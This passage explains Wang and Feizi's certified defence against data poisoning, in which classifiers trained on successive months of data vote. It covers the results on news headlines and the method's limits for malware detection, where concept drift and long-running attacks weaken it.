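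The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot backdate their examples. A vendor can ensure this by recording when it first receives each file. The compilation date stored inside a program would not work, because the program's author can forge it.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. The best single model, trained on the latest month, classified 54.1% of headlines correctly. Having the latest 24 monthly models vote lowered accuracy only slightly. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the vote provably withstood attacks that began up to 8–11 months before the end of data collection, or that lasted up to 6–9 months. The test used no security data.

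Concept drift is likely to be a more serious problem for malware. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on 12 months of headlines instead of one, its accuracy on world news fell from 59.0% to 25.6%, although it improved on some other subjects. If 24 malware models, each trained on one month of data, voted on a file, only the newest would have trained on a family that first appeared last month. Unless the older models detected the family because it resembled earlier malware, the vote would miss it until 13 of the 24 had trained on it.

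A malware author who submits files every month for years also exceeds any limit on duration. Such a limit is better suited to an attack with a clear beginning and end, such as a burst of submissions from a compromised source. A week-long burst might exceed any practical limit on the number of files, but it would affect only one or two of the monthly models. Wang and Feizi note that a vendor can combine limits on duration and number.
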